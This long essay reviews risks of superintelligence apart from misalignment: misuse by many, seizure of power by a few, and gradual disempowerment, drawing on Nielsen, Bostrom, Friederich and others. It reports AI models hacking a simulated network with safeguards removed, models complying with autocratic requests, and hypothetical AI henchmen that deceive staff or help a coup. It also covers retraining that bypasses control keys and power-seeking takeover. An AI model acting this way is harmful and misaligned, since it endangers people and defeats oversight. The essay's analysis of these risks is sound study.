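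In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript in which he tried to criticise his own essay. Some readers had thought he opposed aligning AI at all. He replied by comparing alignment to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. If her arms are weak she does need to strengthen them, but she will still be a bad swimmer if she trains nothing else.

Nielsen also imagines a sceptic raising a criticism that is harder for him to answer. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would have thought widespread ruin the only possible outcome, yet people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen accepts that better government helped a lot. His only answer is that it would be foolish to assume it will improve fast enough this time.

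Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that the first superintelligence might take charge of everything, in which case the result would depend on whether it was aligned. Nielsen concedes that the issue is "genuinely very complicated". He still expects companies to fund alignment without encouragement, and suspects that the work so far has made such an outcome less likely while also hastening it. Byrnes's scenario mostly changes which danger a ban would address. If only one superintelligence exists, many people can't each misuse their own, so the concern is again who controls it.

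Nielsen acknowledges that his argument is simplified. The first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, so it won't immediately put mass destruction within everyone's reach, but he expects cheap versions to follow. The delay would give people only a little time to prepare if algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, an ability that first cost $10 billion in computation to train (an invented figure) would cost $10 million a little over six years later, even if computers got no cheaper.

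### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea behind Nielsen's essay comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

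Bostrom's example of a possible black ball is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. After Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had instead allowed people to make a bomb with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery.

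Szilard sees the danger and wants other physicists to stop publishing, but he can't persuade them without explaining why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he convinces the US government, and it closes every university physics department. The students try to guess the secret, and some succeed. Scientists abroad discover it for themselves. The authorities then try to confiscate all the glass, but glass is everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what will happen destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant police raids. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario because in the other one, society collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

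His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Three features make up the default condition:

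- States can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every state to cooperate, especially where national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

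Even a weapon that is hard to make can threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a project that five semi-skilled people could complete in a year. If it produces one small nuclear bomb, the great majority of cities would probably escape. If it produces a disease that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

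Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen uses a more extreme version, in which the technology is cheap and easy and could kill more than 90% of people. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some scientists fear immune systems would not recognise. Several of the scientists who had been working towards them explained the danger in *Science* in 2024 and gave up the work. That is encouraging, but it was possible because few people had the skills. Their decision to stop would protect people much less if anyone with a superintelligent assistant could continue the work.

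### Why the number of people matters

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. Take exactly one in a million, and suppose that each of these people has a 1% chance of succeeding. (The 1% is invented, to show how the arithmetic works.)

| People able to make an attempt | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least one succeeds |
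|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. While this chance is small, ten times as many people means about ten times the risk. The first row of the table is roughly today's situation for a weapon that takes rare expertise, and the last is Bostrom's glass-and-battery scenario. Superintelligence could move the world down the table by giving more people the ability to attack, even if nobody became more inclined to.

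The calculation treats people as independent, which they aren't. One attack may inspire others, so successes could come in clusters. Defences also work, or fail, against everyone at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the defences stop every attacker, and that otherwise each attacker has a 2% chance of success. Each attacker's average chance of success is still 1%, but for 8 billion people the risk that at least one attack succeeds falls from near certainty to 50%. When very many people are able to attack, the risk therefore depends mainly on how good the shared defences are, and hardly at all on exactly how many people are willing to attack.

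Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and he treats each of these as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers saves civilisation only if the number needed to destroy it falls between the old total and the new one. The range from one million to eight billion deaths per attacker spans nearly four orders of magnitude, and halving covers 0.3 of one, or about 8% of the range.

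### Bostrom's remedies

Making people kinder is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Bostrom also thinks that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic, and that success would itself be a catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does support avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research, or slowing them down so that protective technologies arrive first. A ban on superintelligence resembles both policies, because it would forbid only one technology, but that technology would speed up most of the others, including the protective ones.

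He considers policing and global governance the most promising general remedies. The police would have to catch people before they act, since punishment can't deter someone who is willing to die. In his most intensive version, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

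Surveillance would also have to cover every country. If a single release of a disease could kill billions, one state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger the rest, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. So Bostrom thinks some vulnerabilities would require a world authority strong enough to compel states.

He acknowledges that such a system could shield despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't say whether the protection is worth these risks. An aligned superintelligence would make the surveillance much cheaper and more thorough, and would help whoever ran the system stay in power.

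Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work either. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill. Governments would then need a working system to prevent this within hours or days, but building one takes years.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a technology makes attacking cheaper or more expensive relative to defending. Nielsen uses fire as a counterexample for some people who feel that enormous destruction must be expensive. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but by an estimate he cites, fire cost the United States $55 billion in losses in 2014, and protection against it cost $273 billion. The attacker has a huge advantage, yet cities don't routinely burn down, because people have spent millennia learning how to build them. So a rich society can live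 with a balance that favours attackers if it has the time and money to adapt. Nielsen fears something a few orders of magnitude worse than fire that arrives all at once.

The clearest recent evidence about attack comes from computer security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute had built. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April 2026 the institute had reported the first model to complete a much easier test, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

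Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a criminal with $100,000 could afford 2,000 attempts.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would find it much harder. But this is the right condition for testing Nielsen's argument, because it shows what the models could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Thesis9 reports two other caveats that matter more. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those five hours and cut it off. The test measured how strong the attack was but not how well defenders could respond, which matters just as much to the balance between them.

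Defenders can use the same models. A hospital could pay $50 to have an AI attack its network, then repair the security holes before anyone else finds them. It also has advantages over an attacker, such as a plan of the network and permission to redesign it. In the long run, this could make software very hard to break into. But the hospital has to install the repairs, perhaps on old equipment that it can't turn off, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired hole.

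Scher and colleagues accept that all critical computer systems might eventually be made secure, but think there will likely be a period when AI can attack them and has not yet finished hardening them. The speed of recent progress supports this. It surprised even the AI Security Institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

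Defenders seem to be worse off in biology than in software, though the evidence about AI is more indirect. A software fix can reach a million computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people while the disease spreads on its own. Esvelt's experiment showed that removing a model's biological guardrails is cheap, but it did not test whether a beginner with that model could make anything in a laboratory. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, yet it killed a tiny fraction of the number it hoped to kill, which suggests that much can go wrong between wanting a weapon and using it effectively.

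### What stands in an attacker's way

Aum's failures illustrate a general reply to Nielsen, that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that a very simple bomb design existed, and he refused to describe it. After a book published his remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody built one, perhaps because they couldn't get the nuclear material. Even if a superintelligence gave everybody a bomb design, the material would still be scarce.

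Governments can create similar obstacles in biology. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a rule that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't buy their own synthesis machines. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his pandemic scenario is measures like these, enforced with the help of superintelligence. He points out that people have dealt with thousands of earlier inventions this way, fixing problems as they came up.

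He doubts that it will keep working if abilities jump suddenly. Experts can be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Physical obstacles also protect people only while a weapon needs something rare, and a superintelligence might find a design that doesn't. It might direct robots through laboratory work that a beginner would ruin, or help its user deceive a supplier. How far an AI could do this is one of the main things the misuse argument depends on. The usual definition of superintelligence covers cognitive tasks, so Nielsen had to add the ability to act in the physical world as a separate assumption.

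### The case for giving everyone access

Some people think the safest response is to give AI to as many people as possible. Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that broad access is the best way to put good tools in defenders' hands. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk, so he wants several competing companies as well as open models, and he wants people to use their AIs to check one another's. In *two ai futures to choose from*, he says safety in such a world would come from empowering billions of people and from the resilience of decentralised systems.

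There are good arguments for wide access. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, the other 999,999 still have most of the money, laboratories and computers. If only governments and large firms had the best AI, many of the places that need defending, such as small hospitals and town water systems, would be the last to get protection. Even Nielsen tentatively favours open-source frontier models, partly because outsiders can test them much more thoroughly.

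Naam doesn't deny that people will misuse open models. He says every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed solutions themselves risk totalitarianism. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". But if alignment is solved, the risk comes from a person using an AI. Someone could believe that no model poses an extinction risk by itself and still worry about what a cultist could do with one.

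Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) helps explain why people disagree so sharply about wide access to AI. People who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want everyone to share it, while those who expect superintelligence within three years may think society needs far longer to prepare for the attacks it makes possible. Naam's case is most convincing under the first expectation, but a ban on superintelligence concerns the second.

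Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sees the appeal of a world where everyone has a personal superintelligent AI to protect their interests, since people keep their freedoms partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else. But he warns that such a world won't come about automatically, and that spreading AI widely increases the risk of catastrophe from competition. He would prefer to pause.

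Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will keep up, because they think some technologies that AI makes possible will probably favour attackers permanently. Biological weapons may be one example. Superintelligence might also open up new fields, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against.

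They don't calculate this, but the logic is similar to that of the table above. If superintelligence produced 20 dangerous technologies, and each had a 5% chance of being impossible to defend against, the chance that at least one had no defence would be 64%. If each had a 14% chance, it would be about 95%. But these chances may not be independent. A superintelligence that is very good at defence might be good at it in every field, which would lower the total. "Likely" seems a fair description, but they don't give enough evidence for "overwhelmingly".

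A weapon that nobody can defend against also needn't end civilisation. Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Only nine states have them, and each has a great deal to lose. If the most dangerous weapon a superintelligence invented needed a factory the size of a town, a few governments would build it and the world would face something like another Cold War. But if people could make it with only a laptop and ordinary supplies, deterrence would not stop those most eager to use it.

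## Can access be arranged to avoid both rule by a few and misuse by many?

The fewer people who have access to superintelligence, the more easily they could rule everyone else. Sharing it widely makes that harder, but also gives access to dangerous people, such as members of a doomsday cult. Someone who takes both dangers seriously can conclude that no number of users is safe, and therefore that nobody should build superintelligence.

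*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* reaches this conclusion by considering two designs for an aligned superintelligence, one with fixed values and one that lets whoever is in charge change its values. If the values are fixed, people have to answer every important moral question correctly beforehand. If people can change them, the first person to get hold of the system could use it to take over the world, and wide access would let bad actors do enormous harm. According to the essay, a good compromise between the two designs might exist but is very far off, and it recommends a global moratorium.

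Probably the strongest argument for a ban that doesn't rely on misalignment is that restricting access to superintelligence makes rule by a few more likely, while widening access makes misuse by many more likely. But this treats access as a single thing that people either have or lack, when it consists of several powers that can be granted separately. A society could let everybody ask a system for medical advice, let almost nobody ask it for a virus design, and require many people to agree before anyone kept a copy of it, changed its goals or switched it off. The argument also assumes that the AI obeys whoever has access to it, which not every kind of alignment implies.

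*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise concludes that neither narrow nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and whether people can contest decisions. Anyone who predicts that concentrated power would cause a permanent catastrophe then has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

### Friederich's warning to democracies

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that AI aligned to its operators would endanger liberal democracy even if it worked perfectly. Such an AI would try to do whatever its operators wanted, and because it would be far more capable than any human, it could give them more power than nuclear weapons do. The first operators might use it for good, such as reducing poverty or stopping pandemics. But power could change them, or somebody worse could succeed them, and Friederich thinks the good use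 would almost certainly not last.

He uses Bostrom's distinction between a *transition risk*, which exists while the world changes from one condition to another, and a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a condition does. Misaligned AI is mostly a transition risk, because the danger nearly disappears once people know how to align AI and do so. Obedient AI is a state risk, because somebody could abuse it as long as it exists.

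Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse were 1% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one within a century would be 63%. But if the yearly risk halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18%. Friederich's near-certainty therefore holds only if societies don't get steadily better at controlling these systems.

Democracies could treat superintelligence like a dangerous weapon and let only elected leaders use its most powerful functions, under strict rules. Friederich doubts that the rules would hold. An obedient AI would not resist a leader who broke them, so other people would have to stop him without a superintelligence of their own. Friederich would prefer an AI that obeys no individual operator and that society maintains across generations, somewhat like a university system or a constitutional court. It would help people and respect their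 rights, but would resist anyone who tried to take control of it. This is close to value alignment and has the same drawback, that the AI might also resist correction.

### The tradeoff between takeover and misuse

Friederich's argument supplies half of the dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?*, by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung. If AGI is misaligned, it may disempower humanity. If it is aligned, some people may use it to disempower the rest. (They use "AGI" for AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, which they note others may call superintelligence.)

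Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider objections to both halves of their argument. A misaligned AI might not try to take over, because moderate power would serve its goals about as well as extreme power, or because it would act on a collection of habits rather than relentlessly pursue one goal. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI could take control easily, and that extreme power would help with any open-ended goal. Training selects habits because they are useful, so those habits could include seeking power.

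Once alignment is solved, only the danger of misuse remains, and critics find a gap in Friederich's argument about it. Members of the group an AI is aligned to can use it against outsiders, but if the group includes every being whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders. Whether alignment increases misuse is therefore a factual question about the methods people use.

They argue that many current alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Companies train models on ratings of their answers, from people or from another AI, to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training works against misuse, but a helpful, honest model is much more useful to a murderer than an unhelpful one, and the same methods can later undo the harmlessness. The developers of constitutional AI, in which an AI supplies the ratings, acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious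 systems". Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, can make a model more or less honest, or more or less inclined to seek power.

The danger of each method depends on who can use it. Anyone can try to trick a public chatbot with a cleverly worded request. Retraining a model requires access that companies can withhold, and altering its internal activity requires direct access to the model itself. A model's designers can do all three, and they don't need to trick it into helping them if they can retrain it.

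This evidence comes from language models, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They say it may not apply to superintelligence, because a highly independent AI with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, given its superhuman abilities. But customers may not want an assistant that resists them, and many safety researchers want AI to accept correction, which would also let somebody alter it to help cause a catastrophe.

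They conclude that the tradeoff between takeover and misuse isn't logically necessary and that people can ease it. Research on robustness, which keeps an AI's behaviour stable when it meets strange or hostile inputs, could make models harder to trick without giving anyone finer control over them. Governance looks more promising, because many rules would reduce both risks. Their examples include independent risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and requirements that companies check who their customers are. Another is slowing or stopping particularly dangerous kinds of AI development, so someone could accept their analysis and still support a ban. They don't estimate how much risk any of these measures would remove, which leaves open whether the milder ones would be enough.

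### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An AI that refused to help with coups and massacres would reduce both dangers, whoever had access to it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey their superiors only within the law. An agent would check an order against the law before acting, and could consult human lawyers in hard cases. Current AI can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate statutes into code.

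O'Keefe and colleagues call AI agents that would break the law for their bosses "AI henchmen". A human official who does this may go to prison. An AI henchman doesn't fear prison, so its main reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble. They imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a disrespectful prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Today the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same in a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he could sue nobody. The AI is not legally a person, and the medical staff withheld the medicine only because the AI deceived them.

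Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues take no strong position on whether they should, but point out that officials may need trusted AI to supervise private companies' AI, and that a government without it could fall behind foreign competitors.

Law has some advantages over morality as a guide for AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that democratic legislatures make laws, that laws come from a small set of written sources, and that courts settle disputes about them. Workshop participants also discussed the risk that an AI obeying every rule rigidly would apply laws far more strictly than legislators intended, and the need for designers to decide how it should interpret unclear laws.

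A plotter might also find an order that breaks no rule. In a scenario from Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, a general tells the AI organising a new regiment to make it loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI follows the law itself, but no rule forbids it to create AI that doesn't, so it complies. An AI with better character would see that he was planning a coup, refuse, and report him. Lawmakers could close this loophole with a new rule, but they would have to foresee it before the general used it.

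Existing models show how easily an AI can miss the purpose of an order. *The Dictatorship Eval*, published by Andy Hall in March 2026, tested five leading models on 138 requests of the kind an aspiring autocrat might make, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The hardest requests were for routine changes to software whose code openly served an authoritarian project, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for.

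Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the grades against human judgement. A superintelligence would also understand the code far better than those models did. It might still miss the purpose of a job if the plotter gave each copy only a small part of the work. Hall's test could not measure what the head of an AI company might do by changing the model itself.

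### Requiring many signatures

A reader of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* suggested an AI that would refuse to help with power grabs and whose values people could change only "with multiple stakeholders signing off". This would put into practice the idea of an AI that accepts correction only from a legitimate process. The proposal mainly addresses rule by a few. It would help against misuse only if the protected values included a refusal to help with mass murder.

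Suppose that 15 bodies, such as courts, legislatures and foreign governments, each hold a key, and that any ten can approve a change to the AI. If a plotter has a 20% chance of controlling each body, and these chances are independent, his chance of controlling at least ten is about one in 9,000. If all the bodies are honest and each is 90% likely to approve a correction that the AI needs, the correction will pass 99.8% of the time. Requiring all 15 to approve would make capture almost impossible, but would block about four in five of these corrections. These figures are invented, and they overstate how well the scheme would work, because the bodies would not be independent. One party or one superpower might control most of them at once.

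The essay's author replied that the refusal to help with power grabs would itself be a fixed value, and that if its designers specified it slightly wrongly, nobody could ever repair it. Giving the signatories the authority to change the refusal as well seems to avoid this problem, but then enough of them could vote to abolish it.

A more practical weakness is that the keys work only if the AI checks for them. Engineers with a copy of the model might retrain it to ignore the keys, using the methods that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe. The scheme therefore also needs guards on the computers, and if one government employs all the guards, it can dismiss them. The reader who proposed the idea still favours a pause, or at least a significant slowdown.

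### Tiered access and licences

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests giving many people access to superintelligent advice while withholding specific dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons. A developer could do this by keeping the model on its own servers, answering ordinary questions from anyone, and answering dangerous ones only for laboratories that had passed an inspection. This mainly reduces misuse by the public. It could also help against rule by a few, because voters, journalists and judges with excellent advisers would find it easier to hold leaders to account.

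But whoever decides which knowledge is dangerous will probably have the unrestricted version. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, doubts that the public's weaker AI could balance the stronger AI at the top. If the leading AI is powerful enough to stop everyone else from making superweapons, it is probably powerful enough to defeat those people too. So tiered access also needs something to restrain the people in the top tier, such as an AI that refuses unlawful orders.

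Tiered access also stops working if somebody publishes or steals the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even organisations that invest heavily in security, such as the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches. One theft could be enough, because nobody can reliably recall every copy of a file.

Licensing restricts who may build or buy a system. Only approved companies could train the most capable models, and the government would inspect those models before release and make the companies verify their customers. It could also refuse a licence to any company whose chief executive could retrain the model alone, which would make a company leader less likely to seize power. Licensing does much less to stop a president who controls the licensing agency from doing so. The agency also has to find unlicensed developers, and there will probably be more of them if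 training keeps getting cheaper.

### Shared control or a balance of rivals

Several governments could limit one another by jointly controlling a single superintelligence. They might divide its computers among their territories and encrypt the model with keys that work only in combination, so that no government could use it without foreign consent. Copies would be scarce, which would limit misuse by the public.

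A group is probably safer than one ruler, even if its members are no better than the ruler. Herd thinks most of the risk that truly horrible values prevail would be gone if an AI roughly averaged a few people's wishes and gave none of them anything to gain from a power struggle. *The value of moral diversity* adds that a lone dictator might have only yes-men around him, whereas powerful people who disagree can argue one another into better values.

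However, the leaders of member states sharing a superintelligence could promise to keep one another in office, much as in the deal between heads of state that Torges includes in his estimate. If the members fell out, one could seize the computers on its soil and try to break the encryption.

If governments can't agree to share one system, each might build its own. In an earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd concluded that humanity could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, "but not indefinitely". Few people could misuse them, and no government could easily dominate the others. But a superintelligence can improve itself and invent new weapons, so the balance of power might shift quickly. Herd also worries that whoever strikes first may have a strong advantage.

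Friederich also doubts that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion crosses an obvious line, but an attack with AI could be covert and deniable, so the victim might not know whom to punish. Even a stable balance between states would not protect people from their own rulers.

Some of these measures would work much better together. Several governments could share custody of an AI that refuses unlawful orders, change its goals only by agreement, and offer a restricted version to everyone. The dilemma doesn't rule this out, so the two dangers don't prove that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. But they are a good reason to wait, because most of these safeguards are still proposals and would need to be working before the first superintelligence is built. If a company built one before then, its leaders would have to give up power they already held.

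### Is a monopoly the price of safety?

Some people think that safety requires one actor to hold superintelligence and keep it from everyone else. They argue that superintelligence may let people invent cheap weapons that nobody can defend against, so somebody must prevent others from obtaining an unrestricted copy. That requires finding and stopping secret training runs, even inside hostile states. As training gets cheaper, there are more places to search, and probably only the owner of the most powerful AI could keep up.

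Better defences would not immediately remove the need to restrict access. People would have to invent them and install them everywhere before it was safe to release the AI, since they couldn't take it back afterwards. Somebody would therefore hold superintelligence alone for a while, even if it were shared later. Controlling materials and laboratories might not be easier than controlling AI. If a weapon needs only common supplies, inspectors might have to watch every laboratory on earth, and a government able to do that could probably police AI instead.

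This is a good argument that some concentration of power would be necessary if superintelligence existed and the weapons it made possible favoured attackers, but it doesn't show that one person should be in charge. Most states already claim a monopoly on force, and in democracies, legislatures and courts limit its use. A legislature could vote on a superintelligence's priorities in the same way, provided the AI would not obey a president who ignored the vote.

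Herd goes further and argues that the fewer people control the first such systems, the better. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10%, which is lower than the risk if eight billion people could each build a weapon that nobody could stop. On these assumptions, a monopoly is safer. The comparison changes if defences are good, or if only a few governments have the technology.

The outcome also depends on how the ruler changes over time. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one…*, a debate with Herd, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it disputes the idea that the ruler would eventually ask his AI to help him become a better person. If the ruler had a small, constant chance of asking each day, he would almost certainly ask eventually. But cousin_it argues that most people wouldn't think of it, and that the ruler might become less likely to ask as he settled into his habits.

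Herd prefers a monopoly partly because he fears misalignment: more developers mean more chances for somebody to build an AI that turns on everyone. He writes that without this fear he would be undecided between concentrating power and letting the technology spread, so solving alignment would remove his clear preference for a monopoly. Either way, he would prefer a slowdown or a pause if people could achieve one. Inspectors would still have to look for secret training runs during a pause, but they wouldn't need a superintelligence of their own as long as nobody had built one.

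## Could humanity lose its influence without a coup and without disobedient AI?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if nobody intended it and every AI did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and households would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better. After enough replacements, people would have too little money, influence or understanding to change course.

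Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removed the dependence, the steering would weaken too, since a strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

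All this can happen with only intent alignment, where each AI does what its operator wants. An AI working for a bank or a ministry serves that institution, and nobody has told it to protect the influence of people in general.

### The economy

People do most of the economy's work, and they do it mostly for one another. People in rich countries can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want the money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them for their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour make up about 60%, a share that has changed little for over a century.

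Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI could do the new work as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to use AI, because a firm that waits for human approval decides more slowly than its rivals. A company can also copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, while a new surgeon takes years to train. Employers have to pay people a minimum wage and social security contributions, but face few such costs for software. Some people would stop training for jobs before AI can do them. A student who expects AI to read X-rays won't spend ten years learning how, so hospitals will have fewer radiologists and a greater need for the AI.

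In the milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, people are richer than today, but their spending is a shrinking share of a huge economy. Most of that economy builds and runs computers for purposes few people understand. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food could become unaffordable even while entertainment is almost free.

### What economic models predict

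*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. It classes work as a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy, and as supplementary if the economy can, as with live performance. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some of the supplementary work may be left to people.

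An hour of human work is then worth no more than the computing it saves. If a computer could do an hour of bookkeeping for $20 (an invented figure), no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $20 an hour. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of computing power. Labour's share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows.

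Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. The lower estimate he uses for a human brain is 10¹⁶ operations per second, so eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁵. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹. They would have to become 80,000 times as powerful before labour's share fell to half, and nearly eight million times as powerful before it fell to 1%. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023. At that pace, labour's share would fall to half in about 26 years and to 1% in about 37. AI that needed less computing than a brain would shorten both times, and so would a superintelligence that was good at building computers.

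Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. If they were lower, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI businesses will pay more for. Wages and rents together would still rise in that case, but workers who own no land could be worse off. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose heavily. Wages would adjust gradually if computing power were scarce, but if it were plentiful, firms might automate each task as soon as they could, and pay could drop suddenly.

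In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start to fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. This may conflict less with Restrepo's model than it seems to, because Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages before it. Wages could rise during the transition and then collapse without ending up lower than they began.

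A society could also reserve some jobs for people. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points to a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which priests and judges, for example, must still be human. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Reserving judgeships would also keep human discretion in the courts, which matters more to Kulveit's argument than the judges' salaries do.

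High wages wouldn't preserve the influence workers have now. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that after AGI it wouldn't need their work.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues think of beliefs and customs as competing to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But even the most harmful have needed living people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. AI could write, recommend and repeat such a creed without any human followers. It could also try new versions faster than people learned to resist them.

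People may have good reasons to welcome AI into their culture. Few have a friend with limitless patience, for example, and an AI companion can be one at low cost. Once most friendships, news and art involve AI, anyone who avoids it will lose touch with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

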